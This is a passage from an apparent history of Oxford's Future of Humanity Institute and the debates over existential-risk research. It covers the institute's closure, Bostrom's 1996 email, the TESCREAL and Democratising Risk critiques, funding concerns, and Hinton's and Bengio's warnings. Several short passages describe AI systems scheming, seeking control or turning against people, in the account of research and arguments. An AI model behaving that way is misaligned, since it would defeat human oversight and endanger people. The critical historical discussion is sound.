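In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, which he also sent to FHI's staff and some of its allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Cotton-Barratt hoped the letter would improve the institute. Someone else passed it to the faculty, which now had a respected insider's support for its own complaints. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said that it "set us back administratively by about a year".

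Senior staff considered several ways out. Bostrom could direct the research while a chief executive managed the institute, or FHI could join one of Oxford's colleges. They held talks with the physics department about moving there, and some suspected that the philosophers sabotaged the plan, although nobody has published evidence of that. Dafoe's team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. The rest of FHI could also have left but stayed, partly because people valued their connection with Oxford. Bostrom later told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

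In 2021 the institute moved to Trajan House, on the edge of Oxford. Its neighbours included the Centre for Effective Altruism and other effective altruist organisations. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) records that Effective Ventures shared the premises with FHI and at times provided grants. The building had a nap room, but university rules barred FHI's staff from using it. By the time Singh left in June 2022, FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

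That summer many people at Trajan House, including some from FHI, travelled back and forth to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give enormous sums to effective altruist causes. Ord was apparently one of the few who hesitated. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November, and a court later convicted him of fraud. The scandal did not cause the freeze, which was already two years old, but it deprived FHI of a possible rescuer and gave people at Oxford who distrusted effective altruism a much stronger reason to do so.

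### The 1996 email

In 1996 Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student in London, joined a discussion on the Extropians' email list about offensive ways of saying things. His example was the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people, and he wrote that he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike black people or think it right to treat them badly, but he said most readers would hear the sentence as hatred, and he used a racial slur to show what they would hear. By his own account, he apologised within 24 hours.

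Émile Torres, a former supporter of longtermism who had become one of its leading critics, found the message in the list's archive. Bostrom heard that someone was about to make it public and published it himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called the message disgusting and said it did not represent his views "then or now". That is hard to reconcile with the message itself, in which he wrote that he thought the sentence was true. He said it was deeply unfair that unequal schooling, nutrition and health care sometimes lead to differences in ability. He also said he was no expert on whether genes contribute to differences between groups and would leave that debate to people with more relevant knowledge. He denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured letting parents make wide use of genetic screening.

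The apology drew nearly as much criticism as the email. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* pointed out that Bostrom had not explicitly apologised for what he had said about intelligence. In *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*, titotal (2023) replied to readers who thought nothing in the statement was technically wrong. The writer argued that an apology should be judged on how well it apologises, and called this one of the worst they had seen. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*, the Centre for Effective Altruism condemned Bostrom's words as "reprehensible". Some of FHI's own staff also disapproved. Joyce Ekakoro, a third-year student, told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that it was painful to learn how someone so esteemed in a department where she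 studied had written about people like her.

A university spokesperson condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible", and Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any work for FHI. The staff asked the university what would happen to the institute, but officials would discuss that only with Bostrom, its director.

The investigation ended on 10 August 2023. In the passages Bostrom has published, the university told him that "we do not consider you to be a racist" and that his apology had been sincere. He went back to work. The published passages address the accusation about his character but not what the apology left out, which many of his critics had objected to.

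### Why Oxford closed the institute

Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024 a university computer technician told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April. In its farewell statement, it blamed "administrative headwinds within the Faculty of Philosophy".

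Oxford has said very little about the closure. Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* quotes a spokesperson who called it a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. Ough sent the university detailed questions and received a statement that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research". In an account that Oxford has not disputed, Bostrom says officials told him the university lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He says he asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and they said no.

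The dates partly support that answer. The faculty imposed the freeze more than two years before the email came to light, and someone Oxford had consulted about FHI's future before January 2023 wrote online that relations were already "highly dysfunctional". The email therefore cannot have started the decline. The official denial is weaker evidence about the final decision, because a university that had just cleared Bostrom was unlikely to give the email as its reason. The affair also removed FHI's director for seven months when the institute most needed a negotiator, and it can't have made a college or another department more willing to take the institute in. It probably made FHI harder to save, but the institute might well have closed anyway.

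The shortage of administrators is a plausible explanation. Sandberg himself says that part of the £13.3 million went unspent because the faculty had too few people to handle the hiring. But if that was the main problem, a donor willing to give £13.3 million could presumably have paid for more administrators. The faculty must also have doubted that FHI was worth the trouble, and an academic from another department told Ough that the philosophers "didn't have much regard for it". At a staff gathering in an Oxford pub, Ord said that the institute's closure had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

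### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), in the same faculty, seemed to show how FHI could have survived. It opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good. GPI worked on many of FHI's subjects, shared Trajan House with it and also received money from Open Philanthropy, but it operated much more like an ordinary academic department. Its first director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. Eva Vivalt, an economist who took leave from the University of Toronto, later succeeded her, as Vivalt describes in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*.

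GPI's philosophers published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. Its economics trainees went on to places such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. It also employed people who attacked the case for concentrating on existential risk. One of them, David Thorstad, published an argument in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* in 2023 that is awkward for anyone who thinks the risk is very high. Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, and call it *r*. The number of further centuries humanity can expect to survive is then

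(1 − r) / r

If *r* is 20 percent, the answer is four centuries, and removing all the risk from the present century raises it to five. If *r* is 1 percent, removing this century's risk raises the answer from 99 centuries to 100. The gain is one century in both cases, because people who survive this century still face the same risk in each later one.

The usual reply is that the risk is high now but will fall once humanity learns to manage its technology. If it fell to 0.1 percent per century after this one, humanity could expect to last about a thousand centuries if it survived this century, and removing a 20 percent risk now would add about 200 centuries to its expected future. Ord believes something like this. The case for treating extinction as far more important than other problems therefore depends on a forecast that the future will be much safer, and people who stress the danger do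 not always mention that forecast.

After FHI closed, the writer Gwern named GPI as the closest thing to it left in Oxford, in the discussion *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. Ough called GPI "less zany than FHI, and more academically legible", and cited it as an example of an institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy. Its conventional scholarship seems to have spared it a public quarrel, and Open Philanthropy had recommended two more grants to it, worth about £2.4 million. But GPI closed at the end of July 2025, after seven years, and announced no reason.

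Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty. The lab promised "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. Ough notes that it had entirely new staff and paid much more attention to classical philosophy than FHI had.

### Where the staff went

| Organisation | People from FHI | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Allan Dafoe's team, from 2021 | How governments and companies manage AI |
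| AI Impacts | Katja Grace, who began the project with Owain Evans and others | Surveys and forecasts of AI |
| Forethought, Oxford | Toby Ord and Fin Moorhouse | The transition to superintelligent AI |
| Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research, Stockholm | Anders Sandberg | The long-term future, including the limits of advanced civilisations |
| Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Nick Bostrom | How present actions affect the long-term future |

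Forethought works in Oxford but has no connection with the university. barkbellowroar and others point out in *barkbellowroar's quick takes* that some former FHI people also joined an AI governance group at the Oxford Martin School. That school had paid for FHI's first years.

Others went to companies. Armstrong co-founded a start-up that tries to build safe AI. Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety at FHI in the 2010s, helped develop a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers. Almost every large chatbot has since relied on this method. Leike led safety research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic.

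These careers show that well-informed employers wanted FHI's staff. They also make it harder to count independent opinions about AI risk. Someone who hears the same warning from an AI company, a think tank and a government adviser may be hearing from three people who used to work together at FHI. Sandberg thinks that FHI's staff had developed a shared picture of the future that needed more challenge, and he hopes for more organisations like it that do not all think alike.

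Bostrom had prepared to leave. His new organisation registered as a company in August 2023, the month Oxford cleared him and eight months before FHI closed. In 2024 he published *Deep Utopia*, a book about what people would do with their lives if superintelligent AI turned out well. He told Ough that he had not become more optimistic and was only covering a part of the subject he had neglected. He kept working on superintelligence without a university affiliation, and also told Ough that he was "a free man" and had had his fill of academia.

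### Oxford's name and Oxford's rules

Sandberg advises anyone who wants to found another FHI to "avoid credentialist constraints", meaning rules that let an institute hire only people with conventional academic careers. He says Oxford's insistence on elite postdoctoral posts was particularly hard on minorities and sometimes blocked candidates from under-represented groups.

That is strange advice from someone whose institute owed so much to Oxford's reputation for being hard to get into. If Bostrom could have given an Oxford title to anyone he liked, strangers could have inferred less from it. Cotton-Barratt said FHI "borrowed prestige from Oxford" and later returned more than it took. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that it had returned more, because influence and prestige are different things. A minister may use an idea without knowing where it came from, and philosophers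 at other universities may think no better of Oxford for it.

Still, the rules did not select for what FHI wanted. A postdoctoral post shows that someone can satisfy the experts in one discipline, but Bostrom wanted people who would work across several disciplines on questions with no agreed method. He tested people by giving them a short contract and seeing what they did, and only about 30 percent got an extension. He learned more this way than he could from a CV, but as the philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out, mid-career academics, especially those with families, will rarely leave a permanent job for a two-year one.

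Sandberg's advice is easier to follow once a group has its own track record. In 2005 outsiders had little except Oxford's name to judge FHI by, and its main subject was not yet a field. By 2021 governments and AI companies already knew the work of Dafoe's team, so it could leave the university and hire whom it liked without losing its audience.

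## 2021 to 2026: the charge that academic standing hides transhumanist origins and donors' money

In 2007, two years after Oxford opened its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the American rhetoric scholar Dale Carrico wrote on his blog that he found Nick Bostrom original and liked him as a person. But he complained that Bostrom gave a "cover of completely undeserved respectability" to Eliezer Yudkowsky and his followers, whom Carrico called robot cultists, and he predicted that Bostrom's own reputation would suffer for it. A pseudonymous commenter defended Bostrom by listing the good journals that had published him, and wished that somebody would survey AI researchers. Bostrom and Vincent Müller began such a survey five years later.

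Carrico had a small audience, but from 2021 better-placed critics, some of them inside the institutes, made similar complaints in academic papers. They made three accusations, any of which could be true if the others were false, though readers often treat them as one. Some critics say that research on AI risk descends from transhumanism and eugenics. Others say that its methods depend on values few people share, or that a closed circle with a handful of donors checks its own work.

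### The TESCREAL paper

In April 2024 the online journal *First Monday* published "The TESCREAL Bundle", by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres. Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI systems. As Torres told the interviewer in Sirius, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, they first criticised transhumanism in the 2000s, before coming round to it for a time. The acronym covers seven movements:

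| Movement | Central idea | Usual attitude to superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should take people far beyond present human limits | Divided |
| Extropianism | An optimistic, mostly libertarian form of transhumanism | Hopeful |
| Singularitarianism | People should create a greater-than-human intelligence | Hopeful at first, then divided |
| Cosmism (its modern form) | Minds should merge with technology and spread through the universe | Hopeful |
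| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better | Mostly worried |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning should decide how to do the most good | Many worried, others busy with malaria or farm animals |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-run future is a key moral priority | Mostly worried |

Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the paper in detail. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

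1. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism. The first wave of eugenics tried to control who had children. A second wave, from the 1990s, hopes to improve people within a single generation by altering genes.
2. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or share its members, and they all expect either utopia or apocalypse.
3. The prejudices of the first eugenicists survive among them, as their preoccupation with IQ and some of their leaders' statements show.
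4. Billionaires who belong to these movements, or share their vision, have given them tens of billions of dollars. This money has driven much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).
5. Nobody can properly test a machine that is supposed to do everything. The effort therefore produces unsafe products now, and talk of extinction helps companies avoid responsibility for them.

Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers should build systems with a clear and limited purpose. They rely on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports about money, and histories of eugenics. They have good evidence for the first step. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. For the third step, they can cite messages such as Bostrom's racist email of 1996. They concede that many people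 who work on AGI do not hold these views.

The last step of the paper's argument is the most useful to an engineer, and it doesn't depend on the others. A hospital can test a program that reads chest scans by giving it scans with known diagnoses. It can't test a chatbot the same way, because nobody can list everything people will ask it to do. Someone who had never heard of eugenics could make this argument, and many people who fear extinction would agree with it. The paper mainly attacks building AGI, and it gives little reason to think AGI would be harmless.

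Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both writing about fatal superintelligence by 2002, when nobody was close to building one, and Wang quotes a warning Norbert Wiener gave in 1960, well before any of the modern movements existed. These dates do not fit the simpler history Torres gives in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, that some believers began to worry "as the AGI finish line got closer".

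The fourth step is partly right. Elon Musk and Sam Altman had both praised Bostrom's book before they helped found OpenAI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of CSER in Cambridge, invested early in DeepMind. But large companies also expect to make large profits from AI, and would have had that motive even if the Extropians had never existed.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms into premises and look for evidence of each. They find no evidence that such talk caused the boom in AI investment, and think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both. They also note that critics have made their case mostly in the media and hardly ever in scholarly form, whereas twenty years earlier the people worried about AI lacked academic publications. Co-author Risto Uuk works for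 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. That may matter to readers who judge research by its funding, though anyone can check the paper's reasoning.

In April 2025 the science writer Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, brought a version of the criticism to general readers in *More Everything Forever*. He spends less time than Gebru and Torres on the ideas' origins and more on whether the promised futures, such as cities on Mars and superhuman machines, are possible at all. His book is therefore easier to test against events, and AI has since advanced much faster than the settlement of Mars. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković, 2026), a review of the book in the *Journal of Posthuman Studies*, was unfavourable, but Ćirković was hardly a neutral judge because he had edited a book on catastrophic risks with Bostrom.

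### What the ancestry proves

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression. Researchers who look for racial bias in lending software use both methods, and nobody thinks the methods' origin discredits the results.

Gebru and Torres can answer that they are describing attitudes that survive today. That is reasonable to investigate, but quotations from a few prominent people cannot show how common an attitude is. Gebru and Torres would need to compare the movements' members with similar people outside them, such as other programmers of the same age.

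Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, objects that the seven movements disagree too much to count as one ideology. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* contrasts Yudkowsky, who wants AI research to stop, with the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that anyone who delays it is causing deaths. But Brennan also sees some value in the label, because both men assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. A medieval peasant would similarly notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan complains that Torres treats everyone who joins the conversation as if they held all its assumptions, when an effective altruist may well fear AI without wanting to become posthuman.

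Brennan also argues that the real disagreement is about facts, since anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. This is right if the danger is large, but the case for making extinction a priority depends more on longtermism the less likely extinction is. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, which is serious even without counting future generations. If the chance is one in a billion, the figure is eight deaths, and the case depends almost entirely on the value of people who do not yet exist.

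Many people who worry about AI also have no transhumanist past. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener died before the Extropians organised, and Stuart Russell and Martin Rees came to the subject from computer science and astronomy. Their examples show that people can come to worry about AI without transhumanism, though transhumanists may still have influenced how others heard of the risk.

Historians of transhumanism partly support both sides. Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-politanism*, follow transhumanist ideas from the First World War onwards and connect them with Darwin and early genetics, which supports the link Gebru and Torres draw with the biology of that period. But the early enthusiasts were politically mixed, and included the Marxist scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal. Notes on the TESCREAL paper by Globaia, which makes educational graphics, date the word "transhumanism" to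 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s, which leaves a gap of three decades in the line of descent.

Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mainly American sources on cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence from the 1960s on. She found three ideas of how posthumanity would come about. In the first, individuals remake themselves; in the second, markets produce the change without anyone planning it; and the third adds up everyone's interests over the very long run. Max More's creed combined the first two, and Bostrom's work on existential risk is closer to the third. Another of her essays, *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, treats preventing existential risk as one of the transhumanists' own visions of the future. Her work makes it hard for the field's supporters to dismiss its transhumanist past as an irrelevant accident,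 or for its critics to treat that past as a single doctrine.

Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, goes further in a working paper, arguing that effective altruists strategically turned transhumanist optimism into a concern for safety while still promoting the same technologies. Bostrom did recommend developing superintelligence in the same paper where he warned of it. But Yudkowsky's change of course is hard to explain as strategy, because he had few followers and no reputation to protect when, in 2002, he gave up his own plan to build a superhuman machine. Torres's own historical work also counts against treating the whole field as transhumanist, since Beard and Torres describe only the first of its three waves that way.

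### When a claim's origins matter

The origins of a claim matter most when readers have to rely on the judgement of the person making it. Anyone who can do the algebra can check Russell's result about a robot with an off switch, so it makes no difference who paid for the work. Readers can't check Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from AI that way, so it matters more why the people who make such estimates took up the subject.

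A movement can also supply one of the argument's premises. Transhumanism did this for the part of Bostrom's definition of existential risk that goes beyond extinction. Two researchers in the field focused their criticism on this problem.

### *Democratising Risk*

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER when they posted their paper in December 2021. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the field's best-known books and papers depend on what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines three beliefs:

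- A future with the most advanced technology possible could contain an enormous amount of value, especially in the lives of posthuman beings.
- Failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe.
- People have an overwhelming duty to prevent this failure, if necessary by exceptional means.

They call the approach an ideal type, meaning a simplified model that no single author fits exactly. If people lived fairly and sustainably on Earth for a billion years without much new technology, this would count as an existential catastrophe under the approach, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

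Cremer and Kemp think that few people hold such views. In a survey they cite, 23.6 percent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and only some of those philosophers would want to maximise total happiness. In another survey, from 2007, 90 percent of the 760 World Transhumanist Association members who responded were men. Neither figure measures public opinion, which Cremer and Kemp say needs more research. They accept that an unpopular view may be correct, but they worry that a small group may recommend policies for everyone based on values that most people would reject.

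They argue that Ord's attempt to avoid this problem is circular. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and leaves it to a "Long Reflection", held once humanity is safe, to decide what that potential is. But people can't tell which events threaten that potential until they know what it is. Someone who values progress would see a world that permanently abandoned industry as a disaster, while someone who cares most about equality might find it tolerable.

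Cremer and Kemp propose separating questions that the field usually treats together. Scientists would study what could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Philosophers would study why extinction would be bad and what kinds of society are worth having, and ordinary citizens would have a say in which risks to accept. This would leave most of the argument about AI intact, because Cremer and Kemp agree that almost everyone has reason to avoid extinction. It would exclude futures that count as catastrophes only for people who want to become posthuman.

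Cremer and Kemp also criticise how researchers rank the dangers, arguing that AI comes out above climate change partly because it is easier to tell a complete story in which a machine kills everyone. Specialists in natural disasters study how exposed and vulnerable people are, and how they respond, as well as the hazard itself. By that method, a moderate volcanic eruption could be worse than a larger one elsewhere if it cut off supplies or communications that the whole world uses. Cremer and Kemp repeat the point in the 2024 version of the paper and add that a field looking for one hazard that kills everybody "will end up writing science fiction".

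This is good advice about climate change and volcanoes, whose effects scientists can partly measure. It is less helpful for a hostile superintelligence, which might actively resist people's attempts to respond. Cremer and Kemp made a stronger argument about policy. They pointed out that Ord ranked AI as the greatest danger but recommended research on making advanced AI safe, when he could have recommended delaying or stopping its development. Yudkowsky and others have since called for a delay or a halt.

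### The dispute over funding

On the day the paper came out, Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that she and Kemp had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected them to disagree. She said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. She also said some senior scholars had tried to stop publication, mostly because they feared that criticising central figures in effective altruism would lose them grants from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added that she did not know whether the fear was justified.

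Several funders replied to the post. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help pay for more criticism. Another grant-maker promised that such a paper would not count against its authors or their institutions. A third wrote that whoever had predicted trouble "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy".

These replies are evidence that the funders did not intend to punish anyone, but they could not remove scholars' fear. Researchers rarely learn the real reason an application failed, and in a field with one very large donor they have good cause to guess what that donor would like. Cremer claimed that scholars were afraid, and her evidence is of the right kind to support that claim. She did not report that anyone had lost a grant, and Open Philanthropy supported the Global Priorities Institute while David Thorstad was publishing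 his criticisms there.

Some readers thought the paper had met resistance because it was weak. One called it "poorly argued" and said it covered too much, often citing a source or two where it needed an argument. The same reader thought funders were entitled to withdraw support from people who kept arguing badly, but admitted that someone who accepts a field's usual assumptions may not be able to tell a bad criticism from a good one that rejects them. The paper later entered the field's own literature as the second chapter of an Open Book Publishers collection on global risk, directly after Beard and Torres's history.

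### How a community produces its experts

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", the term Haydn Belfield had used for experts who persuade governments. Ahmed's team was more interested in how such a group persuades itself. Their study, which appeared in *First Monday* in 2024, asks how the community maintains itself and examines four of its activities:

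- **Online community-building:** forums and careers advisers introduce students to the arguments and direct them to jobs in the field.
- **Forecasting:** members put dates and probabilities on future AI, which turns personal judgements into numbers that others can quote.
- **Research papers:** researchers turn the community's concerns into technical problems and often publish the results on its own websites.
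- **Prize competitions:** donors pay for essays or research on questions they have chosen.

The activities reinforce one another. Ahmed's team imagines a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Everyone who might tell this student whether the work is any good came to the subject in much the same way. Money can arrive very quickly. In 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund paid for many of the community's projects before his company collapsed.

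In 2022 the Future Fund invited disagreement by offering prizes of up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the danger. But the fund would have chosen the winners, so critics would have had to persuade the people whose judgement they were questioning.

Ahmed's team describes the AI safety community in depth and deliberately leaves out others, such as the researchers who study bias and other present harms. Physicists and economists also have their own websites, career paths and prizes, so without a comparison the study cannot show whether AI safety is unusually closed. Describing how people came to believe something also doesn't establish whether it is true.

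### Safety and ethics researchers rarely write together

The computer scientists Roytburg and Miller have since made a comparison of this kind in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026). They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, used keyword lists and a language model to pick out 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, and mapped who had written with whom.

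Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stay within one group, a measure called homophily. If the two groups were the same size and people chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50 percent. Very few papers connect the two sides, and 5 percent of them account for more than 85 percent of the links. When the researchers removed the 400 best-connected authors from the map, homophily rose to 90.7 percent, so much of the collaboration between the two fields depends on a small number of people.

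The separation is real, but ethics researchers also work mostly with each other. By the same measure, 68.2 percent of their collaborations were within their own field, compared with 73.5 percent for safety researchers, even though the ethics field has different donors and no Extropian origins. People who share methods tend to write together. Roytburg and Miller tested their result against randomly rearranged networks, but did not compare it with the gap between two other branches of AI, such as vision and language.

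Their categories are also rough. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had used keywords from both lists, which makes it hard to describe the field as two sealed camps. "Safety" here includes work on making software reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and many people who do it have no opinion about extinction. The study left out anything that had not gone through a conference, including the forums where Ahmed's team found the community most closed.

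### Leaving peer review behind

A separate complaint is that safety researchers gave up the academic standing that FHI and CSER had worked for. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (late 2025) describes how researchers built a parallel system for training, funding and publishing without dealing with a university. When the machine-learning professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not submit papers to the usual conferences, they said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

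They have a reasonable case for publishing quickly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. Peer review in computer science has also become unreliable, with some overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. Most machine-learning researchers now post their papers online before peer review.

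The drawback is that mistakes can last longer. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep rediscovering existing methods. Other researchers have compared work on "scheming" AI, meaning systems that secretly pursue their own aims, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. In those studies, hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did. The researchers who draw the comparison want better evidence because they take scheming seriously.

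Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how well researchers check one another's work. Of the ten papers he read, nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie scored them all himself. The test is also hard to pass, because other teams can usually repeat an experiment only after it is published. He would have learned more by checking whether anyone repeated the work later, and by scoring ten ordinary machine-learning papers in the same way.

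Returning the research to universities would not solve everything, since much of it now requires access to models that only companies have. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that lawyers and publicists there searched papers for anything unflattering. Another former researcher said that the company demanded much less evidence for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers. If these accounts are accurate, commercial pressure makes published research less alarming, while dependence on donors who worry about AI probably makes it more alarming.

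### What the donors' money could have changed

*Elites Against Extinction*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, accused billionaires of "quietly bankrolling existential risk research". They did pay for much of it, but fairly openly. Cremer and Kemp used Open Philanthropy's public database to find that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI risk by December 2021. According to Transformer, the same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on the subject since January 2024.

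The main donors to AI safety mostly gave because they were already worried, unlike tobacco companies, which paid for research because they wanted a particular answer. But donors like these can still affect the results without anybody being dishonest. Suppose a hundred equally able students look into AI risk and twenty decide it is serious. Donors pay those twenty to continue, and the other eighty do something else. Ten years later nearly every specialist is worried, although four-fifths of the people who considered the question were not. The specialists' arguments may still be good, but their agreement is much weaker evidence for an outsider than it seems.

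The same people also move between the donors, the researchers and the companies. Transformer gives the example of Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI, founded a research centre from which the testing organisation METR emerged, and became head of safety at a US government AI centre. He is also married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving, Transformer notes. Transformer itself gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, as the article says. This shows that the funder will tolerate public criticism, and how hard it is to find anyone who knows the field well and does not depend on the funder.

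The field has come to depend less on one donor. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis of the field's grants and publications, finds that government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023, after Britain, Canada, the European Union and others began to pay for research. Investors, who expect a profit, have put a further $268 million into safety companies. Governments have more reason than a billionaire worried about AI to fund research that may reach unwelcome conclusions, but they still need experts to choose the projects, and most of the people with experience came from the same forums, fellowships and institutes.

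## 2023 to 2026: prize-winning scientists speak up about AI risk

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had worked for decades on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between simple units, and had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for this work. They did not come to AI risk through the earlier forums and fellowships. On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Hinton, then 75, had left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Three weeks later Bengio published an essay on how AI systems might turn against people.

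### What changed their minds

Hinton already knew the argument. In 2015 he met Nick Bostrom at the Royal Society in London and told him that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070, and that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to Raffi Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom in the *New Yorker*. By 2023 Hinton thought superhuman machines might be only 5 to 20 years away, though he said he had little confidence in that estimate.

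Two comparisons between brains and computers had influenced Hinton. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections and the largest language models of the time had perhaps one trillion, yet a model held far more factual knowledge than any one person. He inferred that the machines' way of learning might be better than the brain's.

The other comparison was between how models and people share what they learn. If a thousand copies of a model each read a different thousand books, each copy works out how its connections should change. A computer then averages the changes and applies them to every copy, so they all learn from a million books. A thousand people who divided up the same books would have to tell one another about them, a sentence at a time.

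With both comparisons, Hinton offered new evidence about how capable machines might become, but they do not show that a capable machine would have harmful goals. On that question, he mostly repeated the older argument, made by Bostrom and others, that gaining more control would help a machine with almost any task.

Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries. After using ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, he thought it could arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. In his essay "How Rogue AIs May Arise", he reasoned that the brain is a biological machine, so an artificial one could match it. A computer that could learn as well as a person would soon do better, he argued, because it could read faster and copy itself. Such a machine would be dangerous if anyone, by mistake or on purpose, gave it a goal that left out human welfare. A method for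 making machines obey would not remove the danger, because some people might order them to kill.

A few years earlier, Bengio had complained about fear-mongering. He later wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work might do great harm, and that thinking about his children and grandson had made the subject hard to put aside. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said he wanted governments to make it a crime to build systems that could overpower people and had "their own self-interest by design".

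Rodney Brooks's objection that Stephen Hawking and others did not work on AI did not apply to Hinton and Bengio. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) states that the three most-cited living scientists in AI are Hinton, Bengio and Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever, and that all three have warned of extinction. Yudkowsky co-wrote the essay and his organisation, MIRI, first published it, so people who had made the argument without credentials were now citing credentialed scientists.

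Knowing how to build neural networks is different from knowing how they will affect society. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he said it might take ten. Software did become very good at reading scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who do much more than read scans. His mistake is a good reason to distrust his dates but a weaker reason to doubt that machines can surpass people, since he was closer to being right about the software than about the profession.

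Hinton has also given very different estimates of the danger. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that he would tell governments there was a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years and, in April 2024, that he thought the risk was "more than 50%". He explained that the higher figure was his own and that he usually gave a lower one to allow for colleagues who were less worried. This is a sensible way to treat disagreement, but if many experts do it, averaging their published figures counts some opinions several times.

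### LeCun, Sutton and other dissenters

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the BBC in June 2023 that the fear of AI taking over was "preposterously ridiculous". He had three main reasons:

- Language models learn from text and understand the physical world less well than a cat does, so they will not lead to superhuman intelligence.
- The wish to dominate evolved in social animals. Orangutans are intelligent but mostly live alone and show little of it, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine.
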